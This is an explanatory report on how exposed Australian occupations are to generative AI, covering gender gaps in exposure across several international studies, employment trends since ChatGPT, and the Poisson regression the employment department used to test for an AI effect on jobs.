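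If AI agents have changed the order of occupations, the most likely result is that some professional and managerial jobs have moved above service jobs in the middle and upper groups, while cleaners and tilers have stayed at the bottom. Graduates would then make up more of the most-exposed fifth than the 43.7% in DEWR's table. This is a guess, because nobody has recalculated the scores for Australia using a 2026 model.

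### Newer scores

Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, revised the version of the ILO index that JSA adapted, updating its scores to reflect recent advances in the technology. The new method gives the language model workers' own assessments of how far AI could automate tasks before it produces scores. The researchers used Polish data and expert reviews, and placed 3.3% of the world's workers in the highest of four exposure categories, according to a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*. Digital and clerical jobs are among the most exposed. This fits the idea that software work has moved up the exposure rankings, although the ILO published the index in May 2025, before the advances of 2026.

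OpenAI no longer relies on exposure alone. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* treats exposure as a measure of technical capability that cannot show which jobs employers will automate, redesign or expand. The company thinks that, for many jobs with high exposure, redesign or growth is more likely than immediate automation. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but JSA and the ILO's researchers also distinguish exposure from job loss.

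DEWR said it would add other scores to its monitoring if they became available. It will have to rework the existing ones because the Bureau of Statistics is replacing ANZSCO with the Occupation Standard Classification for Australia. Jobs and Skills Australia believes its method could be adapted to the new system, whose task lists are more recent and describe narrower occupations. Rescoring those tasks with a current model, unlike converting the old scores, would address the age of both GPT-4 and the job descriptions.

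## Why are women's jobs more exposed, and do other studies agree?

Women's jobs are more exposed on JSA's scores because women do most of Australia's clerical work, and clerical work scores highest for automation. Studies from other countries mostly agree when they define exposure as JSA does, as the potential for generative AI to do a worker's tasks. Among studies that use broader definitions, some find that women are more exposed, some find that men are, and some find little difference.

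### Who does the clerical work?

Australian men and women largely work in different occupations, so a technology that affects some occupations more than others will almost inevitably affect one sex more than the other. JURIST's *Workplace gender segregation ‘a handbrake’ on Australia economy, new report finds* (2025) describes JSA research which found that only one worker in five is in an occupation with a fairly even mix of the sexes, and that nearly 70% of roles have remained heavily male or heavily female for 15 years.

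Women's Agenda listed the ten largest occupations in DEWR's most-exposed fifth, with women's share of each:

| Occupation | Women |
|---|---|
| General clerks | 84% |
| Retail managers | 50% |
| Software and application programmers | 17% |
| Accountants | 52% |
| Receptionists | 95% |
| Contract, program and project administrators | 55% |
| Accounting clerks | 81% |
| Purchasing and supply logistics clerks | 44% |
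| Advertising and marketing professionals | 61% |
| Checkout operators and office cashiers | 75% |

Four of these occupations are at least three-quarters female: general clerks, receptionists, accounting clerks, and checkout operators and cashiers. In the other six, women's share averages about 47% (unweighted), slightly below their share of the whole workforce. Women are therefore over-represented in the largest exposed occupations because of a few clerical and cashier jobs, not because exposed work in general is female. According to Jobs and Skills Australia, 3.7% of employed women are general clerks.

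### How large is the gap in Australia?

The researchers Risse and Stephenson compared the two ends of JSA's ranking in an article published by The Conversation in August 2026, which also appears as Switzer's *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed*. Of the 20 occupations with the highest automation scores, 15 are female-dominated, including five in which at least 80% of workers are women. Four are gender-balanced, and only one, financial dealer, is mostly male. Of the 20 with the lowest scores, 17 are male-dominated and three are female-dominated. Many of the high-scoring occupations are in clerical and administrative work, which is more than 70% female and provides almost one in five women's jobs.

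Jobs and Skills Australia had described the same scores much more mildly, finding that women were on average only "marginally more exposed" to automation, and also to augmentation. The two descriptions are compatible. About 32% of women work in the most-exposed fifth of occupations and 12% in the least-exposed fifth, compared with 23% and 26% of men. If the most-exposed fifth scored 0.55 on average, the least-exposed fifth 0.17 and all the others 0.30, women's average score would be 0.36 and men's 0.32. More than half of women, including nurses and teachers, work in the three groups in between, and a list of 20 occupations at either end leaves out nearly all of these women. Such a list also counts every occupation once, no matter how few people work in it.

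Which figure matters more depends on how employers use AI. If they cut jobs roughly in proportion to the number of tasks AI can do, the averages are the better guide, and women are at slightly greater risk than men. If they cut jobs only where AI can do most of the tasks, the occupations at the top of the ranking matter more, and most of those are female-dominated.

Risse and Stephenson also looked for signs that employers had already begun replacing these workers. In June 2026, online vacancies were about 22% lower than a year earlier for personal assistants and bookkeepers and about 9% lower for general clerks, compared with a fall of 1.7% across the whole workforce. Over the same year, vacancies rose by 5.5% for concreters and 14.3% for electricians. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing demand for clerical workers, but clerical work had been in decline for years before ChatGPT,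 and demand for concreters and electricians depends on how much is being built. Fewer vacancies also mean fewer openings for newcomers, but not necessarily fewer people in work.

### Twice, three times or five times as exposed?

The ILO, whose method JSA adapted, reports larger gaps between women and men than JSA does. On its 2025 index, 9.6% of women's jobs in high-income countries are in the highest of four exposure categories, compared with 3.5% of men's. Rogelberg (2025), in *AI in the workplace is nearly 3 times more likely to take*, presented these figures as the relative chance that AI will take a woman's job or a man's, but the index does not measure that chance. The highest category is also only a small part of the work that AI could affect, since 34% of all employment in high-income countries has some exposure, according to a summary of the index by Gmyrek and colleagues.

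In a March 2026 brief, *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work*, ILO researchers applied an ILO exposure index to data from 84 countries, according to OHS Reps' *ILO Report*, a notice on a site for Australian workplace safety representatives. They found at least some exposure in 29% of female-dominated occupations and 16% of male-dominated ones. The categories with the highest risk of automation included 16% of female-dominated occupations and 3% of male-dominated ones. Women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries, and more than 40% of women's employment was exposed in several, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines.

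Readers may therefore see reports that women are nearly twice, nearly three times or more than five times as exposed as men. These ratios measure different things. The 2025 figures are shares of jobs in rich countries, while the 2026 brief uses shares of occupations, counting a tiny occupation as much as a huge one. The ratio also depends on the threshold for exposure. In the brief, it rises from 1.8 for any exposure to more than five for the highest categories, because the jobs that language models could most fully take over are largely clerical. The ratio is only about 1.4 for DEWR's most-exposed fifth, which is a much broader group.

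The ILO explains the gap by the tendency of women and men to work in different occupations, which it attributes partly to social norms and women's larger share of caring responsibilities. It expects generative AI to affect the quality of jobs more widely than their number, for instance by changing tasks, increasing workloads or reducing workers' autonomy.

### Why some studies find no gap

*Algorithm and Eve*, an OECD policy brief using 2022 data from 22 countries, finds that men and women have roughly the same exposure to AI overall. Australia belongs to the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, but was not among the 22. The brief defines exposure as the overlap between the abilities an occupation requires and the abilities of AI, much as Felten's index does. An engineer who uses AI to test more designs and a clerk who has lost data entry work to AI both count as exposed.

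The occupations with the highest exposure are therefore mostly professional and managerial. Women hold fewer than 35% of jobs as IT professionals, chief executives, and science and engineering professionals, though they make up more than half of business professionals. Clerks and teachers, most of whom are women, rank somewhat lower. Across all these jobs, the OECD found little difference in exposure between men and women. But it warned that clerical workers could be at particular risk from generative AI, citing the ILO's earlier work, and noted that women without tertiary education hold many clerical jobs.

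Even the direction of the gap can depend on the measure. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Women's Employment in Europe*, applied two measures to workers in 16 European countries and got opposite results. Women looked more exposed on an early version of Felten's index. In 2019, they made up a third or less of workers in each of the four least-exposed tenths of the workforce, but between 39% and 53% in each of the other six. They looked less exposed on a measure by the economist Michael Webb, which compares the wording of AI patents with descriptions of what workers do. On that measure, women made up 76% of workers in the least-exposed tenth and only 26% in the most-exposed. Patents include inventions such as software for detecting cancer or identifying damage, so Webb's measure covers much more than the office tasks that a chatbot can do.

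*When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* (Cerquitelli, 2026) found in a single dataset that exposure to language models was higher in female-dominated occupations, while exposure to AI innovation more broadly was concentrated in male-dominated ones.

| Source | What counts as exposure | Who is more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Skills Australia | Generative AI's potential to automate tasks | Women, slightly on average |
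| ILO | Generative AI's potential to affect or automate tasks | Women |
| Cerquitelli | Language models | Female-dominated occupations |
| Cerquitelli | AI in general | Male-dominated occupations |
| OECD | Overlap between a job's abilities and AI's | Roughly equal |
| Albanesi and colleagues | The same kind of overlap, using Felten's index | Women |
| Albanesi and colleagues | Overlap between tasks and AI patents | Men |

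Even studies that define exposure in similar ways can disagree. The OECD and Albanesi's team both measured it by an overlap of abilities, but only Albanesi's team found women more exposed. They studied different countries and grouped occupations differently, which may explain the disagreement.

Measures of automation are more relevant to whether generative AI will replace office workers than measures that also count productivity gains, such as an engineer's. But these automation measures cover only generative AI. The OECD pointed out that men without tertiary education, such as drivers, machine operators and building workers, often have low exposure to AI but a high risk of automation when all technologies are included. So even if women are more at risk from generative AI, they may not be more at risk from automation in general.

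Men and women in the same occupation may also use AI differently, which none of these scores reflects. The OECD cited a Danish study in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points among people with similar tasks in the same workplace. If workers who use AI well become more valuable to their employers, women could fall behind even if they keep their jobs.

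Women are also underrepresented in the jobs AI has created. They made up 26% of people hired into AI occupations in the United States in 2025, according to LinkedIn figures reported by Adkins (2026) in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*. This gap matters more for pay and influence than for total employment, at least so far. The OECD put the people who develop and maintain AI systems at just above 0.3% of employment in its member countries, so even an equal share of those jobs would offset few job losses among clerks.

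### Have women lost work in exposed occupations?

In Europe before generative AI, women's employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations. Albanesi and colleagues grouped each country's workers by occupation and sector, and measured how the women in each group changed as a share of the country's total employment between 2011 and 2019. Ranking ten percentiles higher for exposure was associated with a 2.9% increase in that share on Felten's measure and 2.2% on Webb's. These increases are relative, so if the women in one group made up 1% of a country's employment, a 2.9% increase would take them to about 1.03%. The estimates were about twice as large as those for men and women combined, and almost every country showed a positive relationship.

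The economists read this as a sign that AI can benefit women's employment, especially where women are well educated. The relationship was stronger in countries where women's education had risen most relative to men's. But that would also happen if better-educated women had simply moved into professions that happen to be exposed. The OECD leaned towards this explanation when it found a similar pattern for 2012 to 2022. Over that decade women's share of chief executives rose from 25% to 32%, and their share of science and engineering professionals from 27% to 31%. AI probably wasn't the main reason for either change. Neither study is strong evidence of what language models will do to receptionists, since the European data end in 2019 and the OECD's in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

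More recent American figures are less encouraging for some women. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, compared employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. It estimated that at an exposure score of zero, men's employment fell by 4.9% and women's by 0.1%. At a score of 3.5, the top of the scale shown, men's rose by 17.8% and women's by 0.5%. The change in women's employment hardly varied with exposure, while men's employment grew much faster in the more exposed occupations.

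The average hides a large difference by education, which Adkins reported from the same analysis of 480 occupations. The figures show how employment growth changed with each extra point of exposure:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither figure for people with degrees is statistically significant. In the United States, the women who lost ground in exposed occupations were those without degrees, who often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Having a degree seems to have protected women in Pew's data, whereas news coverage of DEWR's report named women and graduates together. The gains for less-educated men are less impressive than they look, because most of these men work in jobs with little exposure, such as truck driving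 and construction. Pew did not establish that AI caused any of these changes, and the period since its baseline includes the upheaval of the pandemic as well as the arrival of ChatGPT.

Payroll data show a different pattern. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Stanford researchers had used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow 4.6 million American workers in more than 730 occupations. Women's job growth had lagged men's by roughly the same margin in jobs with little exposure to AI as in highly exposed ones. If AI were the main cause, the gap should have been much wider in the exposed jobs. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but they come from different samples and methods, and an average across all women could hide losses among those without degrees. For now, it is safer to say that some American women in exposed jobs have fared badly than to say that AI is the reason.

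### Who could find other work?

Losing a job does less harm to someone who can easily find another. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well workers in 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the American workforce, would cope with losing theirs. Their index of "adaptive capacity" has four components:

- the typical worker's liquid savings, after subtracting unsecured debts
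- how similar the occupation's skills are to those needed in other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or that the US government expects to grow
- how densely populated the local labour markets are where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The researchers put the four components on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked the results. A score of 14 means workers in the occupation are, on average, better placed than only 14% of American workers. The researchers measured exposure using Eloundou's scores, which are not limited to automation.

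| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

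Office clerks and financial analysts are equally exposed, but the analysts are far better placed to find other work. Across all occupations, workers in more exposed jobs tend to have higher adaptive capacity (a correlation of 0.50), largely because they tend to have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most-exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million of them, or 4.2% of the whole workforce, were in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity.

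About 86% of those 6.1 million workers, or about 5.2 million, are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The index does not include sex, so the figure again reflects which jobs women and men do. Only ten occupations make up the vulnerable group, and general office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries account for about 5.0 million of its 6.1 million workers. Receptionists narrowly miss the cut-off. Including them would have added nearly a million people, so the size of the group depends heavily on the cut-off.

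These results weaken the case for treating graduates as a single group at risk. Many exposed professionals have savings and skills that other employers want, although Manning and Aguirre ranked accountants and programmers only in the middle of the highly exposed occupations. The results strengthen the concern about women in clerical work. Similarly, Cerquitelli found that exposure in male-dominated occupations is concentrated in skilled, well-paid jobs, while in female-dominated occupations it is about as high in low-paid work as in high-paid work.

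The index has serious limits. A high score means workers are better placed than most others, but it doesn't guarantee they would find a comparable job. Much of the evidence behind the index also comes from local layoffs, after which similar jobs still existed elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, payroll clerks and receptionists at the same time, each group would lose its obvious alternatives. Many might turn to child care, which has little exposure to AI, but that could make jobs there harder to find too.

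### Is there an Australian equivalent?

There is no direct Australian equivalent. In the closest analysis, Jobs and Skills Australia examined which jobs workers in each occupation usually move to next. It built one index from how often people change jobs, how many different occupations they move to, and how evenly they spread across those occupations. A second index combined the automation scores of people's current occupations and their usual destinations. It captures the risk, largely left out of the American study, that a displaced worker may move into another job that AI can automate.

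The agency found 76 occupations with low mobility and high exposure along the usual career path. In 66 of them, including telemarketers, librarians and keyboard operators, workers typically move into jobs that the agency did not class as growing. It counted a job as growing only if modelled employment in 2035 was at least 0.5% higher with full adoption of generative AI than in its ordinary projections. Secretaries were among only eight occupations whose workers typically move into growing jobs that use similar skills and require at least as much skill, whereas in the American study they were among the least adaptable highly exposed workers. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is a good reason not to apply the American results directly to Australia.

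The Australian analysis does not account for savings, age or local labour markets, and it relies on job moves from before generative AI. Jobs and Skills Australia also did not split its list of 76 occupations by sex or say how many people work in them, so there is no Australian equivalent of the 86% figure. It found that women were more likely to move from jobs with moderate potential for augmentation into highly automatable ones, but did not say by how much.

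## How have the most exposed occupations fared since ChatGPT?

Employment in the most-exposed fifth of occupations grew 5.6% in the three and a quarter years from ChatGPT's release to February 2026, or about 1.7% a year. This was the slowest growth of the five exposure groups. Employment in the least-exposed fifth grew 9.5%, or about 2.8% a year. If the most-exposed group had grown at that rate, it would have had about 3.7% more workers in February 2026.

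DEWR found that all of the weakness dated from the beginning of 2024. By February 2026, employment in the most-exposed group was slightly lower than it had been two years earlier, while the other groups had kept growing. A delay of about a year after ChatGPT's release is plausible if firms had to try out AI tools before changing how many people they hired, but many other causes could also have affected employment in that time.

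### Hours and job advertisements

Employers can cut hours or stop advertising more easily than they can cut staff, so hours and job ads should fall early if AI is reducing demand for workers. The department subtracted the least-exposed group's figure from the most-exposed group's. The table below gives the results in percentage points, and the last column shows the change that would fit widespread displacement by AI.

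| Most-exposed minus least-exposed | Average, 2010–2020 | November 2022 | February 2026 | If AI were displacing workers widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.1 | More negative |
| Growth in hours worked | −0.1 | −3.5 | −2.6 | More negative |
| Growth in job advertisements | −0.2 | −2.2 | −4.2 | More negative |
| Unemployment rate | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.2 (November 2025) | Towards zero, then positive |
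| Share of all employment | 8.5 | 8.3 | 7.4 | Smaller |

In November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, the gaps in employment and hours growth between the most-exposed and least-exposed occupations were both wider than in February 2026. In between, the most-exposed occupations grew faster for a while, then fell behind again. The latest employment gap is within its typical range, which the department defined as the middle 80% of readings in the decade before COVID-19. The hours gap is slightly outside its own. Gaps of about this size have therefore occurred before without generative AI.

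Job advertisements fell by at least 37% in every exposure group after November 2022. AI is unlikely to explain most of this fall, since advertisements for electricians and cleaners fell too. But advertisements for the most-exposed occupations are back near their pre-COVID level, while those for the least-exposed remain further above theirs. The growth gap has been negative ever since ChatGPT's release. Its size is not unusual, but its effect builds up the longer it stays negative. However, the department's modelling suggests that advertisements for exposed jobs were already lagging before ChatGPT.

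### How unemployment in exposed occupations is measured

The unemployment gap is the most worrying of these figures. People from the most-exposed occupations have long had lower unemployment than people from the least-exposed. But the gap shrank from 1.2 percentage points in November 2022 to 0.2 three years later, the smallest DEWR found in at least 20 years of data. This was mainly because unemployment rose among people from the most-exposed occupations, rather than fell among those from the least-exposed.

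The advantage averaged 1.7 points in the decade before COVID-19 and began to shrink around the start of the pandemic. A third of the total 1.5-point narrowing had happened by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Looking at broader types of work, the department found that unemployment among professionals and among clerical and administrative workers had risen from unusually low rates back to pre-COVID levels. Other types of workers had seen smaller increases or none.

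An unemployed person has no current occupation, so the department used their last one. It calculated each group's unemployment rate by dividing the number of unemployed people who last worked in the group by that number plus the number now working in it. For example, if 960 people work as clerks and 40 unemployed people last worked as clerks, the unemployment rate for clerks is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.

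Now suppose ten of the 40 find work as carers. The rate falls to 30 out of 990, or about 3%, although there are no more clerical jobs than before. The ten new carers count as employed in a low-exposure occupation, even if they earn less or would rather have stayed in an office.

The rate also leaves out people looking for their first job and unemployed people who haven't worked in the past two years. The survey doesn't record a last occupation for either group, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Labour Force Survey Standard Products and Data Item Guide, May 2015*. The rate therefore misses a school leaver who can't find a first job as a receptionist, and a typist who lost a job three years ago and hasn't worked since. Someone who gives up looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

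These omissions could hide a lot of harm, especially if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. The same omissions affect the least-exposed group, so it is hard to tell whether the true gap has narrowed by more or less than the published one.

### Programmers, telemarketers and call centre workers

Employment has not fallen in most of the occupations with the highest exposure scores, so the scores have not been a good guide to job losses so far. DEWR found that, of the six highest-scoring occupations, only call centre work employed clearly fewer people in February 2026 than in November 2022. There were about as many keyboard operators and filing clerks as before. The number of telemarketers had risen slightly, despite a long decline, and the number of human resource clerks had also increased after some volatile years. The number of travel advisers was recovering from the pandemic,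 mainly because borders had reopened.

Call centre workers also rank first on Anthropic's measure of how people use Claude, so their decline is consistent with an effect of AI. But keyboard operators rank second, and their numbers have held steady. Figures for small occupations are also unreliable because few survey respondents work in each one. The department grouped occupations by exposure partly to reduce this noise.

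Software developers are the clearest example of an exposed occupation that has grown. Information Age named them among the most exposed workers in its coverage of the report. Although technology firms have blamed AI for some of their job cuts, Australia had 199,000 software and applications programmers in February 2026, about 40,000 (25%) more than in November 2022.

Three related occupations did less well. Employment rose modestly among database administrators and security specialists and fell slightly among business and systems analysts. It fell more sharply among web developers and multimedia specialists, though only back to its pre-COVID level after a surge in 2021. Total employment across the four occupations still grew solidly.

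The job cuts in the news are small by comparison. DEWR cites a March 2026 ABC report that Atlassian was cutting 1,600 jobs worldwide. The department's data end before then, but even if programmers in Australia had held all of those jobs, the cuts would have reversed only 4% of the increase since ChatGPT's release.

Programmer employment may have grown because AI makes software cheaper to write, so customers order more of it (the productivity effect). It is also possible that demand for software would have grown just as fast without AI. The employment total is consistent with both explanations, and it could also rise while firms hired fewer junior programmers. Without programmers, employment in the most-exposed fifth of occupations would have grown by less than 5.6%.

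### Were these jobs already in decline?

The department's main alternative explanation is that many exposed occupations were declining as a share of employment long before ChatGPT. These occupations include much of Australia's routine cognitive work, meaning clerical and sales jobs that follow set procedures and that earlier software could partly automate. Borland and Coelli (2022), in *The Australian labour market and the digital economy*, found that this work's share of employment was constant from 1986 until the early 2000s and had fallen by 5.0 percentage points by 2021.

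DEWR extended the comparison to February 2026. The share of workers in routine cognitive jobs fell from about 23.5% in early 2015 to about 20%, and it stayed close to its earlier trend after ChatGPT's release. The number of people in these jobs was still slightly higher than in late 2022. Their share fell because other kinds of work grew faster, particularly non-routine manual jobs such as cooking.

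The most exposed fifth of occupations shows much the same pattern. Its share of employment fell from 28.7% in February 2015 to 27.0% in February 2026, and the department judged that it fell at a similar pace before and after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence against a sudden change in November 2022, but weaker evidence against a later one. Employment in the group stalled only from 2024, so an average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release combines the stall with the better year before it.

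The comparison also depends on the least-exposed fifth, which was losing share too before ChatGPT but has since recovered some of the loss. Its largest occupation is aged and disabled carers, and the department noted that health and care services had expanded since the pandemic. If governments pay for more carers, the growth gap between the two groups widens even if no clerk loses a job. Some of the difference between 5.6% and 9.5% may therefore be unrelated to AI or to changes in clerical and programming jobs.

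The way routine work declined in the past also matters for interpreting the unemployment figures. Borland and Coelli estimated that the share of people aged 15 to 74 in routine cognitive jobs fell by 2.3 percentage points between 1986 and 2020. If people had kept moving between types of work, and into and out of employment, at late-1980s rates, the share would have risen by 1.4 points instead. Changes in how often people moved into or out of employment explained only about a fifth of the decline.

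Routine office and sales work shrank mainly because its workers moved to other kinds of jobs more quickly. If AI speeds up these moves, much of the adjustment will not appear in unemployment by exposure group, because a clerk who becomes a carer is then counted as a carer. The recent rise in unemployment among people from exposed jobs may mean that such moves have become harder, although a weaker economy would have the same effect.

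### The hiring boom and interest rates

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, at the height of the boom that came between the pandemic decline and the later slowdown (Borland 2026, *Decline to Boom to Slowdown*). Vaccines, the end of restrictions, low interest rates and government spending had pushed unemployment to its lowest level since 1974. This makes ChatGPT's effects hard to measure, because almost any indicator would look worse when compared with that month. DEWR therefore also used averages from the decade before COVID-19.

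| Indicator | Pre-COVID average | November 2022 | February 2026 | If AI were displacing workers widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.2% | Higher |
| People aged 15 and over in work | 61.6% | 64.2% | 64.0% | Lower |
| Volume underutilisation | 7.6% | 4.4% | 5.5% | Higher |
| Hiring rate | 5.1% | 5.5% | 4.2% | Lower |

Volume underutilisation is the share of the hours people want to work that they are not working. It covers unemployed people and workers who want more hours, so it would capture hours lost if employers responded to AI by cutting shifts. Like unemployment, it has risen since the boom but is still well below its earlier average. Unemployment had edged up again to 4.4% by May 2026, according to DEWR's media release.

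The department thought higher interest rates and global supply disruptions were more plausible causes of the rise in unemployment than AI. Unemployment began to rise in late 2022, when hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot. But higher interest rates affect the whole economy, so on their own they do not explain why exposed occupations fell behind. They would do so only if they hurt office jobs more than care or building work, or if office employers had hired too many people during the boom, and both are possible. The department also listed migration, trade and shifts in demand between industries as changes that could have affected some occupations more than others.

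Only the hiring rate is weaker than its pre-COVID average. This rate is the proportion of workers who started with their current employer in the past three months, and it would be expected to fall if firms were using AI instead of recruiting. However, the decline seems to have come from workers switching employers less often. People without jobs were still moving into work at a higher rate than before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with AI keeping newcomers out of work across the economy. The hiring rate had also been trending down for years and was about as low in early 2020.

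### Is the mix of occupations changing faster than usual?

DEWR also measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, as a check that does not rely on exposure scores. It used a dissimilarity index, which adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment from one quarter to the next, whether up or down, and halves the total.

Take an economy with three occupations:

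| Occupation | Share last quarter | Share this quarter | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30% | 27% | 3 |
| Carers | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| Electricians | 40% | 41% | 1 |

The changes add up to 6, and half of that gives an index of 3%. This means 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore last quarter's mix. Halving avoids counting each shift twice, once where a share falls and again where another rises.

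The index fell from 5.9% in November 2022 to 5.5% in February 2026, though it should have risen if AI were eliminating jobs in some occupations while others grew. The February figure is a little above the 2010–2020 average of 5.2% but within the typical range, and the index had been rising slowly over the long term. The department also found no acceleration among young workers.

The index records only net changes, so a reading of 5.5% does not mean that one worker in 18 changes occupation every three months. If 50 clerks became carers and 50 carers became clerks, the index would not change. It also picks up seasonal swings and sampling errors. Because the calculation ignores whether each change is a rise or a fall, errors in different occupations add up instead of cancelling out. The department averages four quarters to reduce this noise, but cannot remove it all.

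This makes the index better at detecting sudden upheaval than gradual decline. The most-exposed fifth's share of employment fell by 1.7 points over 44 quarters, or about 0.04 points a quarter, which is far smaller than the index's level of 5.5%. If AI displaced a tenth of the group's workers in one year and they all found jobs in less exposed occupations, the group's share would fall by 2.7 points, or about 0.7 points a quarter. The index would then rise to 6.2% at most, only slightly above the 5.9% recorded in November 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected anyone's job.

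## How did the department test for an effect of AI?

DEWR tested whether the relationship between AI exposure and employment growth changed after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, exposure made no detectable difference to growth. Since then, employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure has grown more slowly than in an occupation with average exposure, by about 0.14% a quarter. The difference adds up to roughly 2% by February 2026.

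### A simple version of the test

Imagine an economy with only two occupations. Clerks are one standard deviation above average exposure and carpenters one below. These are their hypothetical growth rates per quarter:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Carpenters | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Gap (percentage points) | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Clerks were already lagging by 0.2 points, so only the further widening of the gap, by 0.4 points, counts as an effect of AI. The two occupations are two standard deviations apart in exposure, so the change is 0.2 points in quarterly growth for each standard deviation. A boom that added a full point to both growth rates would not change this result.

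The gap in employment growth between more exposed occupations, such as clerical work, and less exposed ones, such as carpentry, widened, and a quarter of that change came from faster growth in the less exposed group. The department's model cannot separate faster growth in one group from slower growth in the other, so a negative result could partly reflect strong hiring in less exposed occupations.

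### The data

The department's model covers 355 occupations over 45 quarters, for a total of 15,975 observations. The department treated the first 32 quarters, up to November 2022, as the period before ChatGPT and the other 13 as the period after. It started the data in 2015 to have enough quarters from before ChatGPT without going back to the global financial crisis. It left out defence jobs, which the Labour Force Survey does not cover, and a few occupations that JSA had not scored.

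The department converted JSA's scores to standard deviations from the average. Its published averages imply that one standard deviation is about 0.15 on JSA's scale. Routine manual jobs, for example, average 0.23, which is 0.12, or 0.8 standard deviations, below the overall average of 0.35. An occupation one standard deviation above average therefore scores about 0.50, slightly less than accountants.

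### The equation

In words, the core model is:

> Expected employment = exp(occupation effect + quarter effect + βpre × exposure × quarters before + βpost × exposure × quarters after + βshift × exposure × after-ChatGPT marker)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Expected employment | The number of people the model predicts in one occupation in one quarter |
| Occupation effect | A constant for each occupation, which allows for some being much larger than others |
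| Quarter effect | A constant for each quarter, which captures anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general boom |
| Exposure | The occupation's JSA score, in standard deviations from the average |
| Quarters before | A count that rises to zero in November 2022 (November 2021 is −4) and stays at zero afterwards |
| Quarters after | Zero up to November 2022, then a count that reaches 13 in February 2026 |
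| After-ChatGPT marker | 0 up to November 2022 and 1 afterwards |
| βpre | The extra growth per quarter that went with each standard deviation of exposure before ChatGPT |
| βpost | The same for the period after ChatGPT |
| βshift | Any one-off jump or drop in exposed occupations when ChatGPT arrived |

The exponential function, exp, makes the effects proportional. If one of the terms in the brackets falls by 0.01, expected employment falls by about 1%, whether the occupation has 2,000 workers or 200,000.

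The department's main result is Δβ, which is βpost minus βpre. It corresponds to the change of 0.2 points in the example of clerks and carpenters. The department included both trends because it expected firms to take time to adopt AI and adjust their staffing. A more conventional design would use only the one-off shift, which would suit a technology that changed employment all at once.

### Why use a Poisson model?

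The department estimated the equation with a Poisson model instead of ordinary least squares (OLS), the most common form of regression. OLS could estimate the equation if the department took logarithms of both sides, but zero has no logarithm, and in some quarters the survey found nobody working in certain small occupations.

Researchers often get around this by adding one to every figure before taking logarithms. Chen and Roth (2022) show in *Logs with zeros?* that the results then depend on the units. Suppose an occupation grows from no workers to 1,000. The logarithm rises by 6.9 if economists count individual people, but by only 0.7 if they count in thousands. For an occupation that grows from 100,000 workers to 101,000, the rise is about 0.01 either way. The choice of units therefore determines how much weight the empty occupations get. Chen and Roth re-ran published studies that had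 used a similar workaround, and in half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than its original size.

Uneven errors can also distort OLS estimates based on logarithms, as the department notes, citing simulations by the economists Santos Silva and Tenreyro. Survey figures for small occupations vary much more, in percentage terms, than those for large ones, and the department found this pattern in the errors of its own OLS model.

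A Poisson model uses employment itself, so it can handle zeros, and it copes better with uneven errors. Statisticians developed it for counts, but the estimates can be sound even if employment does not follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the equation is right about average employment, given an occupation's exposure and the other terms. These are good reasons to use the model, but the choice affects the result, because the OLS estimates showed no change in the relationship between exposure and employment.

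### What the model found

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| βpre | 0.000037 | −0.0011 to 0.0012 | 0.951 |
| βpost | −0.001381 | −0.0027 to −0.000046 | 0.043 |
| βshift | −0.001191 | −0.0176 to 0.0152 | 0.887 |
| Δβ | −0.001418 | −0.0026 to −0.000239 | 0.018 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. Values below 0.05 count as statistically significant, so only βpost and Δβ are significant.

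The estimate of βpre is almost exactly zero. It implies that an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure grew about 0.1% more in total than the average occupation over the 31 quarters from February 2015 to November 2022. Clerical work had been shrinking as a share of employment for years, but programmers and other professionals also have high exposure scores, and their growth may have offset the clerical decline. The interval for βpre is wide enough to allow for a modest relative decline in more exposed occupations over this period.

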